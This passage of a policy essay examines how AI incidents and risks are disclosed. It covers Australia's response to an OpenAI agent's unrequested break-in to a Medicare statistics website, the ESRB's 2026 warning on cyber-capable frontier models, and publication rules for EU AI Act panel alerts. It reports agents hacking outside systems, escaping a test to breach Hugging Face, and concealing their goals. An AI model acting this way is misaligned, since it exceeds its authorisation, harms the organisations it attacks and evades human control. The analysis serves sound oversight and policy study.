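Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident on 10 November, and the government accepted all of them. One was to consider requiring companies to report, within a fixed time, any case in which an AI system misbehaves or causes a cyber incident. Companies now decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. The government plans legislation for 2027. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, but the reporting deadline is still unclear.

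The government published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It may have had security reasons for withholding parts of the review. But the public still can't see what the reviewers concluded about OpenAI's delay or the government's own, and has to rely on emails released at a senator's request.

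A deadline would help only if someone reads the reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a company that must report within days will report more false alarms than one that investigates for a month. An agency that checks its inbox once a day on weekdays would not see a report sent on Friday night until Monday. Requiring companies to telephone a named official might have saved more time in September than a shorter deadline.

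### What the timing cost and gained

The late notice to Services Australia gave OpenAI time to check its facts. Because the warning was private, the agency could also close the website nine days before the public heard about it, so attackers had no working site to target when the news came out. But OpenAI would have kept both advantages if it had sent a short private email in August. If the agency had then responded as it did in September, the website would have been offline by 17 August instead of 15 September.

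Somebody else might have found the flaw during those 29 days. If the chance of that was 1% a day, it came to about 25% over the whole period. The statistics on the website weren't very sensitive, so even another breach might have done little harm. OpenAI's greater loss was probably the government's trust. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, who had met Altman about a week before the email arrived, later described the breach as "utterly unacceptable".

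OpenAI's email also contained two warnings that different people needed. The first was about a flaw in one website, which only the agency had to know about immediately, and private notice dealt with it well. The second was that an agent had broken into a government system without being asked to, which concerned every organisation whose website such agents visit. OpenAI could have published the second warning in August without naming Australia or describing the flaw, and other organisations could then have checked their own records for similar visits.

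Anthropic took the opposite risk by publicising the model early. It told criminals and rivals that a model could find flaws in the most widely used software, when most of the flaws found were still unpatched. But the early publicity also allowed organisations outside the project to start preparing months before similar models spread, and an independent body to check the claim while the public was still arguing about it. The staged disclosure limited the risk, because Anthropic had withheld the model and the details an attacker would most have wanted.

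One case was about what a model could do and the other about what an agent had already done, so they don't show that publicity works better than private notice. Both disclosures fit the companies' interests fairly well. Anthropic announced an ability that customers would pay for, and OpenAI was slow to report an embarrassing mistake. If companies generally behave like this, the public will hear too much about how powerful AI models are and too little about what goes wrong with them. Two cases can't establish such a pattern, though, and OpenAI did send an email that no law seems to have required.

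Unlike a developer, an authority issuing an official alert has no model to sell. It can also compare reports from several developers and describe a danger without recommending anyone's product. But officials may warn too often so that nobody can blame them after an attack, or say little because the failure was partly their own. They also depend heavily on developers for information, as Australia's government did. By Kwon's own account, it might never have learned that there was anything to warn about.

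## The ESRB's public warning about frontier AI models, June and July 2026

In March, the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting* (2026) called the risk of a cyber attack on critical infrastructure "elevated" because of geopolitical tensions, and did not mention AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a week later. When the General Board next met, on 25 June, it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe" and adopted warning ESRB/2026/3 on frontier AI models, its second general warning, following one in 2022.

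| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | General Board meets and sees an "elevated" risk of cyber attack |
| 25 June | Board raises the rating to "severe" and adopts the warning |
| 2 July | ESRB publishes the new rating |
| 7 July | ESRB publishes the warning and an analytical note; the ECB writes to bank chief executives |
| 16 July | The EU's Official Journal prints the warning |
| 31 October | Banks' action plans are due at the ECB |

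On 2 July, the ESRB's General Board reported in *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) that cyber risk had become severe and that frontier models had caused a "structural increase" in it. The Board didn't yet mention that it had adopted a warning. The ESRB was probably following its usual practice of reporting on a meeting seven days later, but the effect was similar to Project Zero's practice of publishing a bare notice first and the details afterwards.

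The Board published the warning five days later, on the same day as the ECB's letter to the largest euro-area banks. The ECB dated its letter 7 July, but in the warning, adopted on 25 June, the Board wrote that the ECB "has requested" plans from these banks by 31 October. Either the ECB had settled its demand before the Board voted, or somebody updated the text afterwards. In both cases the officials coordinated the two documents, and the published warning did not prompt the ECB's demand.

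### What the Board wrote

The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) mainly argues that frontier models leave banks far less time to repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. The ESRB's analytical note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), adds that releasing a patch can speed up an attack, because a model can use the patch to find the flaw and target anyone who hasn't installed it.

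Suppose attackers need 12 hours to do this and a bank needs 72 hours to test and install the patch. The bank is exposed for 60 hours each time, even if the finder of the flaw keeps the technical details secret. Skipping the tests is also risky. The note cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which by some estimates cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

The Board also described three asymmetries, including one between attackers and defenders. Attackers can use a new model immediately, while banks have to keep their services running, test every change and wait for their suppliers. The Board expects the models to strengthen defences gradually over the next few years, with attackers ahead in the meantime.

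Another gap is between rich and poor institutions, because some defence costs are fixed. If the necessary staff and tools cost €5 million a year, a bank with €5 billion in income spends 0.1% of it on them, while a bank with €50 million spends 10%. The Board worries that the weakest institutions could endanger the rest.

The last asymmetry is between the EU and the countries where the leading developers are based. The note names Mistral, in France, as the only prominent developer in the EU. It also describes how Anthropic and OpenAI first gave access to their new cyber models mainly to American institutions, then to institutions in a few other countries, and later to some in the EU, though not in every member state. Anthropic then suspended access, citing American export controls. The suspension didn't last for everyone, since Anthropic expanded an access programme in October, but it showed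 the EU that a foreign government could suddenly cut off its banks' access.

The ESRB therefore wrote that the EU needs measures to secure "adequate and proportionate access" to newly developed models. It opposed deals covering only certain kinds of institution or certain countries, because they would split the EU's single market in finance. But access depends on private companies and foreign governments, which the ESRB can't formally address.

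### Sorting the content

The three documents of 7 July differ in how much they disclose of each thing a warning can reveal.

| | Warning | Analytical note | ECB letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a risk exists | A possibly permanent increase, with no fully effective remedy yet | The same | Faster and larger attacks, but not "entirely new risks" |
| Who carries it | Less well-equipped institutions | Smaller banks and crypto firms, among others, in invented scenarios | No particular bank |
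| How harm would happen | In outline | At greater length, without usable methods | In outline |
| What to do | Broad aims | Very little | A detailed list and a deadline |

The ESRB's press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), uses the word "severe", but the warning itself does not. The reverse was true in 2022. The new warning also gives savers less reassurance. In 2022 the Board could point out that banks were well capitalised, but capital only covers losses and can't restart a payment system.

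The Board named no bank and no AI model in the warning. Secrecy was probably not the reason for omitting the models, because the Board named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in the note as the only two that developers had announced. It added that its analysis wasn't limited to them. Leaving names out of the warning keeps it from going out of date when the next model appears. The ECB's letter doesn't name a model either, but the law firm Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* describes it as a response to "Mythos-class" models. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* names OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

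The note came closer to creating stigma for banks. It describes three hypothetical scenarios. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models against smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. One bank fails, customers of other small banks move their deposits to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks. In the next, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and central banks for years. In the worst, a hostile state disrupts payment systems while spreading false information to frighten the public.

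The ESRB stressed that it wasn't implying any of this was likely. Still, the 2022 warning gave savers no way to tell which banks were safer, whereas the first of these scenarios suggests that they should choose a big one. The ESRB calls moving money after repeated disruptions "irrational". It might be a mistake for savers as a group, but it can be sensible for an individual saver to leave a small bank with weak defences if others are already leaving.

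### What a rival developer could have learned

Other AI developers probably learned almost nothing new about capabilities from the warning. By July they could read Anthropic's own account of Mythos, the scores from Britain's AI Security Institute and the British authorities' joint statement of May, all of which were more specific than the ESRB's description. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the joint statement also covered the models' speed, scale and cost.

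The most specific evidence in the note comes from the same British institute. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of its simulated company attack on average, and the ESRB writes that the latest models can complete every step. They did so in their best attempts, but even the newer version of Mythos did not succeed every time.

In a slightly more suggestive passage of the note, the ESRB observes that developers had trained these models mainly to write good code, and infers that a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could be even more capable. In Bostrom's terms this is a small idea hazard, since a company that can train a frontier model would probably think of it without the ESRB's help.

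The official interest shown in the warning may encourage competitors more than its technical content does. A developer that reads that European authorities consider these models dangerous and want more access to them can reasonably expect customers in Europe.

### Access, autonomy and the fear of a race

In its press release, the Board went further than in the warning and called on the EU to build up its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy in this critical area". A critic could read this as an invitation to join the race that makes the models dangerous, especially since the Board framed the problem partly as foreign powers gaining an advantage.

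The harm another competitor would do depends on its skill. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, when teams know one another's skills and enmity is at its maximum, a European developer that cut the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%. If it stayed behind the existing runner-up, the chance would not change.

Wider access also gives criminals more logins they might steal. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of losing control of its login in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. A stolen login is less dangerous than a stolen model because the developer can cancel it, but an attacker might find many flaws before then.

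The Board may instead have wanted to equip defenders who had been left out. American banks could search their systems with Mythos in the spring. On 8 July, TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported that euro-area banks lacked access to the restricted versions. If attackers will eventually get comparable models, as the ESRB expects, these banks lose repair time while they wait. Using an existing model also wouldn't involve them in building a competing one.

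This reading fits the request for access better. The ESRB also suggested in the note that existing industry initiatives could include frontier models, so that banks respond together. A shared team could search the software that hundreds of small banks use without giving each bank an account, which would reduce the risk of theft.

The call for autonomy is harder to judge because the Board didn't explain it. Unlike a European frontier model, European testing centres and better-trained supervisors would help defenders without adding a competitor. The suspension of access probably gave governments a stronger motive to build a European model than anything in the press release did. In his July letter to the *Daily Mail*, Bailey instead asked for international coordination on testing frontier models before their wider deployment. Authorities would then learn early what a model can do, and the developers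 racing to release it would face some limit.

### The ECB's letter

The ECB set banks a deadline, which an ESRB warning can't do. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every bank that the ECB supervises directly, about 110 in all according to OKdiario's *El BCE aumenta la presión sobre los bancos*. These include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*), so some of the banks with early access to Mythos also had to answer.

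Each bank had to submit a plan by 31 October setting out measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to install more patches faster, get better at detecting intruders, and check whether their suppliers could keep up. They were to protect systems connected to the internet first. In the longer term, they were to replace obsolete technology and practise recovering from attacks. She also told them to immediately fix the weaknesses that ECB inspectors had already found.

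To free up staff for this, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The trade-off seems reasonable, although supervisors will wait five months longer for data on the same subject.

Buch wrote that the models amplify existing risks, whereas the ESRB had announced a "paradigm shift". Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* reports that the ESRB had warned of the potential collapse of banks' cyber defences. But the ESRB had written about a collapse of "time buffers", meaning that banks have less time to react, which is serious but doesn't imply that their defences will fail.

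### How others responded

The three ESAs (2026) endorsed the warning on the day it came out and urged financial firms to adapt their defences. They also said they were asking critical technology suppliers about their plans to cope. The ESAs' support was unsurprising because their chairs vote on the ESRB's Board.

The Bank of England, which has no such tie to the ESRB, reached a similar view in a report published the same day. The summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes higher cyber risk to both rapid advances in AI and "differing access" to it. Bailey (2026), in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, added that outages could become more likely as firms hurried to install patches. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ESRB and the Bank both relied on tests by the AI Security Institute. If those tests overstated the danger, both could have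 made the same mistake.

The banks' public tone was calm. The British trade body UK Finance (2026) understood the Bank of England to be saying that cyber risk wasn't new, but that frontier AI could change its speed, scale and economics. Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, had called in June for urgency rather than alarm. In private, some bankers were more worried. OKdiario, relaying Reuters, mentions a senior executive at a large European bank who feared serious damage to financial markets within six months. One anonymous prediction isn't much evidence, but it suggests that official reassurance hadn't convinced everyone with inside knowledge.

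AI developers had no formal role in this process, since only addressees have a right of reply. Anthropic and OpenAI could comment like anyone else, but the Board didn't have to tell them about the warning beforehand or hear their objections. This is an odd gap, since the warning was about their products and they know more than the Board about what the models can do.

### What happened after July

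On 31 July the three authorities followed their endorsement with the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). According to their announcement, they called for supervisors to take a consistent approach across banking, insurance and securities markets. They drew on the ESRB's warning, existing rules and a European Commission action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The warning therefore had some influence as a shared reference for supervisors, even if the rules stayed the same.

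Before the October deadline, supervisors had also begun asking banks about the AI systems they used. OKdiario reports that euro-area supervisors wanted banks to map these systems, including those of their suppliers, and to show that they could shut down and restart their systems in a controlled way.

The ECB has since received the banks' plans, according to *Τράπεζες* on the Greek site newmoney. Supervisors will discuss each plan with the bank concerned. The ECB will also compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, but Buch didn't promise to publish those conclusions. Withholding them is sensible because a list of banks that can't install patches quickly would help criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the plans are any good.

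In November the public got aggregate figures instead of bank names. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of banks and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. These figures can't show whether the warning worked, because the banks had only just submitted their plans. Naming the deficient banks might achieve little, since a saver would learn hardly anything from hearing that her bank was among the 92%. She would need to know how serious its deficiencies were.

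The ECB is also preparing the letter on encryption that Buch announced in July, according to myportal.gr's *ΕΚΤ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. The ECB wants banks to move faster to encryption that future quantum computers couldn't break. In a survey of 85 EU banks, only 8% had a working plan for this. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a hurried change could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for a smoother one. An authority that uses warnings to speed up preparations should count this kind of added expense as a cost of the warnings.

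### Was there any sign of lost confidence?

There is no clear sign that the warning made people distrust their banks, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a small effect. Share prices on 7 July would be a poor guide. The Bank of England announced that day that it planned to reduce large British banks' leverage requirements by about 0.2 percentage points, which could have pushed their shares up. It also warned that investors were betting heavily on AI's success (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*), which could have pushed shares in general down. Anyone who follows the ESRB had known about the "severe" rating since 2 July, so a researcher would need to look for a reaction on that day too.

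Attacks hadn't given savers much reason to leave either. Income Magazine's *BCE*, relaying Reuters, reports that the ECB found malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most did little damage. About a third of incidents started with outside suppliers. These figures don't show that the Board's warning was wrong, because most of that period came before the warning and the Board was worried about the next few years.

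A cyber attack also threatens savers in a way a backstop can't fully address. Deposit insurance repays people if their bank fails, but it doesn't help a customer who can't pay for food because the bank's systems are down for three days. She has a reason to keep some cash at home even if she is certain she will never lose her deposit.

The ECB now recommends this. In November it said banks should tell customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack hits their bank. The advice is fairly safe if customers withdraw the cash gradually, before an attack. If a million customers of one bank each withdraw €200 over 250 working days, the bank loses €800,000 a day, which hardly affects it. If they all try to withdraw it on the first afternoon of an outage, the bank has to find €200 million in banknotes while its systems aren't working.

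Savers may be calm partly because they haven't heard about some attacks on banks. In the third quarter of 2026, a bank in Cyprus was under attack for 200 hours, more than eight days. Newmoney reports that the attack became public only later and that it had unsettled bankers in Greece. Whatever tools the attackers used, the bank's customers could not have reacted to the attack in the weeks after the ESRB's warning, when they were most likely to connect the two.

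## Alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel: confidential or public

The EU has a panel of scientists whose formal alerts must each concern a particular AI model, so publishing one would single out a company. The ESRB's 2026 warning, by contrast, named no model. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced on 1 June that the panel had 60 members. According to the Commission's page about the panel, members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in universities.

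### What triggers an alert

A qualified alert is a notice from the panel to the AI Office that gives the panel's reasons. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, allows the panel to send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a non-profit's overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains those conditions. A model meets them if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The panel can therefore send an alert about a model because it is powerful, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

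Each alert must give a contact at the company that provides the model, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add other information, including evidence it gathered itself. It doesn't have to prove its suspicion or propose a remedy.

It is less clear whether the panel can send an alert about a model that its developer is still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that this raised questions about whether the Act covers such escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the Act is enough to deal with them.

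### From the panel to the AI Office

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which means 31 of the current 60. The ESRB can adopt a warning with 13 of its 37 votes at an ordinary meeting, so even a confidential alert needs broader support than an ESRB warning.

An expert who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes against. But the regulation allows the panel's rules to include a silence procedure, under which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, inactive members would help an alert pass.

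Members can start work on an alert at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An expert who wants to give an unwelcome warning may therefore have to work unpaid, and may also need documents from the developer. A third of the panel can authorise a request for these documents, but a rapporteur (a member the Commission has appointed to lead a task) must submit it, and the AI Office can refuse it.

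The panel sends the finished alert through a secure interface, where it can also correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information from the developer, have the model evaluated, or require changes to the model or its withdrawal from the market. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

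The ESRB relies on publicity because it can't order anyone to act. The AI Office can give orders, so the panel has less need of publicity to pressure a developer, but it may need it to pressure the AI Office.

The AI Office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. Although the AI Office has to inform the AI Board, which represents the Member States, before it uses its powers, neither Article 90 nor the regulation requires it to report an alert that it closes. It could therefore close an alert without anyone outside the panel and the Commission knowing about it.

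### What the public can find out

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It specifically protects trade secrets, investigations and security interests. The panel's members have also signed confidentiality declarations, and the Commission can dismiss them for breaking the rules. These duties cover the information in an alert more clearly than the fact that the panel has sent one. The AI Office could probably announce that an alert exists without revealing anything confidential, but it doesn't have to.

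Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. An alert may lead the Commission to add a model to the list. But a model can also be listed because its developer reported using enough computing power to qualify, and the article doesn't require the Commission to say why it listed a model. If a model is already listed, an alert about it changes nothing that the public can see.

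Article 12 of the implementing regulation comes closest to requiring that alerts be published. It requires the panel's secretariat to publish the opinions and recommendations the panel gives as part of its tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". In its call for experts, the European Commission (2025) listed alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks under Article 68. One could therefore argue that a reasoned alert is a kind of opinion, and that the secretariat must publish its non-confidential parts.

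The argument for keeping alerts confidential seems stronger. The regulation covers alerts in a separate chapter and requires secure transmission, while Article 12 lists what the secretariat must publish and doesn't mention alerts. The Commission could easily have added alerts to that list if it had wanted to publish them. Still, the text doesn't forbid publication, and a court might have to decide if someone requested an alert under the EU's access-to-documents law. The Commission could refuse the request to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless it found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

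The panel could reveal a concern before it sends an alert. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The public would learn roughly what worried the panel from a hearing on, for instance, AI models that attack banks. A developer that took part might guess that its own model was under discussion.

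The panel's rules of procedure might settle some of this, and the regulation requires the secretariat to publish them. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't include them. The Commission's online copies of Article 90 and the implementing regulation show no amendments, but the copy of Article 90 is undated and may not include a recent change.

### Has the panel issued an alert?

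No alert seems to have become public by December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, presented its role to the Member States on 18 November, but doesn't mention an alert. Neither does the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers a meeting on 23 November. The AI Office can keep alerts secret, so the panel may have issued some that these reports leave out.

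The panel has already influenced an investigation in another way. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Such informal help may make alerts rare, much as ESRB officials can write a letter instead of issuing a warning.

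The Commission also named both companies when it reported on these requests, so it was evidently willing to identify developers publicly before the investigation was over. A developer can therefore attract unwelcome attention from regulators without any published alert.

### How the rules compare with the ESRB's

EU legislators wrote detailed rules for publishing ESRB warnings. The rules for alerts leave most of the same questions open.

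| | ESRB warning | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Usual subject | A country, a sector or the whole financial system | One AI model |
| Formal recipient | Governments and other public bodies | AI Office |
| Votes needed to issue it | Majority of members present | At least 31 of 60 members |
| Who decides on publication | General Board | Not specified |
| Majority for publication | Two-thirds of votes cast | Not specified |
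| Who must hear before publication | The Council and the addressees | Not specified |
| Who has a right to reply in public | The addressees | Nobody |

In practice, the Commission would probably decide whether to publish an alert. The AI Office receives the alerts and also runs the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's research centre. This creates a conflict of interest like the one on the ESRB's Board. If the AI Office has closed an alert that later proves correct, publishing it would expose the office's mistake.

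EU law should give a right of reply to the company whose model the panel describes. The ESRB gives that right to the addressee of a warning, but the addressee of a panel alert is the AI Office. Copying the ESRB's rule would therefore leave the developer, which has the most to lose, with no right to answer. The alert must already include a contact at the company, so one phone call would be enough to warn it a few days before publication.

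Article 94 of the Act gives developers procedural rights to defend themselves if the Commission later plans to act against them. Those rights would be of limited use to a developer that had already lost customers because a suspicion about it was published.

### Stigma, trade secrets and advertising

A public warning about a bank can start a panic that brings the bank down. A public alert about an AI model is less likely to cause the harm it describes in this way, because the model doesn't become more dangerous when customers leave. But the developer can still lose sales and investors, and the stigma may last for years, as it did for the American banks that reopened late in 1933.

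The panel needs only a reason to suspect a danger, so some alerts will be wrong. Suppose three out of ten are unfounded. If the AI Office published every alert immediately, three companies would suffer because of a mistake. If it used its two weeks to check the alerts first, it could close some of the unfounded ones privately. But the other seven models would remain a danger during those two weeks, and their users wouldn't know.

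Customers may also wrongly conclude from a correct alert that a rival's model is safer, and switch to one that is just as dangerous but that the panel hasn't examined. A company that had volunteered information could then lose business to one that had kept quiet. Other developers who saw this might tell the panel only what the law requires, much as banks became reluctant to borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation after its borrowers' names came out in 1932.

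How much the law requires developers to report is uncertain. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that developers may not have to report future ones. Herbosch is a member of the panel, so he knows the subject well but also has an interest in getting better information. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to both the public and the AI Office. If reporting is voluntary for some later incidents, developers who fear a published alert could choose not to report them, which would leave the panel with less evidence.

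Trade secrets are a problem mainly when the evidence comes from the developer. An expert who obtains a company's documents through the AI Office must promise to use them only for the stated purpose, so an alert based on them might be convincing but hard to publish. If the panel relied on tests that anyone could repeat, there would be few trade secrets to protect, though publishing the tests might help attackers. In either case, the model's name is rarely a trade secret, so commercial confidentiality alone doesn't justify concealing which model the alert concerns.

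An alert could also work as an advertisement, because a report that a model may have high-impact capabilities suggests that it is among the most powerful available. A small developer might be pleased to appear next to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Article 52(6) list could be even better publicity, because it is permanent and being on it doesn't imply a mistake. But a listed developer also has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, and the expense gives developers a reason not to seek a listing just for the prestige.

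The effect of publishing an alert depends on what it describes. A bank might want to buy a model that the panel considers unusually good at finding software flaws, but would probably avoid one whose safeguards fail. An authority could make the publicity less flattering by describing weak safeguards instead of impressive abilities, but that would make the model more attractive to criminals looking for one to misuse.

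### A worked example

The AI Office could compare the harm that publication prevents with the harm it adds. Suppose a model would cause 10 units of expected harm over the next year if nobody issued an alert. A public alert that names the model but withholds the method lets defenders avert 3 units. It also adds 1.5 units by attracting attackers, and encourages rivals to release similar models four months earlier, which adds 0.2 units a month, or 0.8 in total. The net gain is 3 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 units, so the expected harm falls to 9.3.

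If the alert reveals how to make the model cause the harm, the attackers' share rises from 1.5 to 4. Publication then results in a net loss of 1.8, and expected harm rises to 11.8.

| Alert | Harm averted | Added by attackers | Added by rivals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, without the method | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Public, with the method | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| Public, without the method, rivals eight months earlier | 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
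| Private, to selected defenders | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 |

In the third row, only the effect on rivals changes. Publication without the method has a net gain of zero if it brings rivals' models forward by 7.5 months. If everyone already knows such models are possible, publication may not bring them forward at all, in which case the net gain rises to 1.5. The AI Office should therefore worry more about rivals when the danger is new than when another company has already announced a similar model.

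In the last row, the AI Office passes the alert to selected organisations, which avert 2 units of harm. That is less than the public could avert, because many people who need protection aren't on the list. The alert attracts few attackers and rivals learn nothing from it, so the only added harm is 0.1, from the small chance of a leak, and the net gain is 1.9.

The private alert loses this advantage if the selected organisations are unlikely to receive it and act. If the chance that they do is 40%, it averts 0.8 on average. Subtracting 0.1 for leaks leaves 0.7, the same as for the public alert, so the public alert is better if the chance is below 40%.

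Article 90 lets the panel send its alert only to the AI Office, so it doesn't provide for a private alert to defenders. The AI Office could pass on a warning, but it would have to respect the confidentiality rules, and it might do more good by dealing with the model itself. Suppose it has a 30% chance of getting the developer to add a safeguard that prevents 6 of the 10. This averts 1.8 on average, whether or not the alert is public. If publication raised that chance to 50%, the public alert would avert another 1.2, ignoring any overlap with the defenders' work. Its net gain would then be 1.9, the same as the private alert's.

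The choice in this example therefore depends partly on how the AI Office responds to public pressure, which nobody can know until it has handled a few alerts. The example also covers only one year and leaves out the harm that stigma does to a company, which is undeserved if the alert turns out to be wrong.

### Four ways to handle an alert

The main argument for a private alert is that the panel can raise a suspicion early without ruining a company. In the regulation's recitals, the Commission defended the majority vote by pointing to the "possible implications" of an alert for a developer, which would be much worse if the alert were public. Secrecy also makes it easier for the panel to correct a mistake. It can withdraw an alert through the AI Office's interface, but people who had read a public alert would still remember it. CEP's argument that analysts are franker when they don't write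 for an audience applies here too.

However, the AI Office could ignore a private alert without explaining itself to the panel or the public. The IMF's closed briefings are a discouraging precedent, since they seem to have changed few policies. The AI Office has more direct powers than most of the ministers at those briefings, and it must decide on an alert within two weeks, but it can meet that deadline by closing the alert.

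A private alert with a publication date would give the AI Office and the developer time to act, and would assure everyone else that they would eventually hear about the danger. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) describes a similar proposal. In an October 2026 letter, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international registry of significant security incidents that should eventually become public. They meant incidents that had already happened, so the letter is weaker support for publishing suspicions.

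The publication date should depend on who has to make the repairs. A few weeks might be enough for a developer to change a model on its own servers, but other companies would need longer to fix flaws that the model had found in their software. If the AI Office closes an alert as unfounded, it could publish its reasons on the same date. This would reduce the harm to the developer from the news and let outsiders check whether the AI Office had dismissed the alert too easily.

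The panel probably couldn't introduce such a system alone. It adopts its rules of procedure on a proposal from the secretariat, which must also agree to them, so the AI Office, as secretariat, has a say in any rule that would expose its own decisions. EU legislators could set the date in law, which they did not do for ESRB warnings.

A public notice that omits the model and the method avoids revealing trade secrets and gives attackers little help. Officials already make such statements. Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, reports that Virkkunen told a Finnish broadcaster in August, without naming a model, that the EU considers loss of control over AI one of its most serious security risks. Her statement may have prepared the public for stricter rules, but a hospital or bank could hardly have used it to decide what to repair. A more useful notice would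 identify the kind of system in danger and the precautions to take.

Leaving out the name also spreads suspicion to other companies. If five developers each have a model that fits the description, a customer who knows nothing else might give each model a 20% chance of being the dangerous one, and four developers would lose some trust because of a problem they don't have. If only one or two models fit, most readers will guess the name anyway. In July 2026, the ESRB knew of only two announced models with special cyber abilities, so a notice that didn't name the model would have done little to protect its developer.

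A full public alert best satisfies the public's claim to be informed. People who use a model, or whose bank or hospital uses it, bear part of the risk, and they can't protect themselves or judge the AI Office's response if the alert stays secret. Openness also gives people a reason to trust the experts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that a scientific panel has to earn trust through transparency and that much of its value comes from showing where its members disagree. They criticise the UN's panel for not publishing its members' interests. The EU's panel does publish its members' interests, but outsiders who can't read its alerts can't tell whether those interests influenced what it wrote.

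The UN's panel has since published something close to a full alert. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face incident, and the brief names OpenAI. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

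The UN brief shows that experts can publicly assess a danger in one company's systems, but it doesn't show what happens when they reveal a previously unknown danger. OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, so attackers and rivals had less to learn from the brief, and it probably added little stigma.

Bengio co-chairs the UN's panel and is also a member of the EU's. If the EU's panel had sent an alert about the same incident, the panel's confidentiality rules could have prevented him from revealing what OpenAI had told the AI Office, but he could still have used published evidence to reach similar conclusions in public. An alert's main message can therefore become public even if the alert stays secret, especially when 60 experts who often speak in public know its contents.

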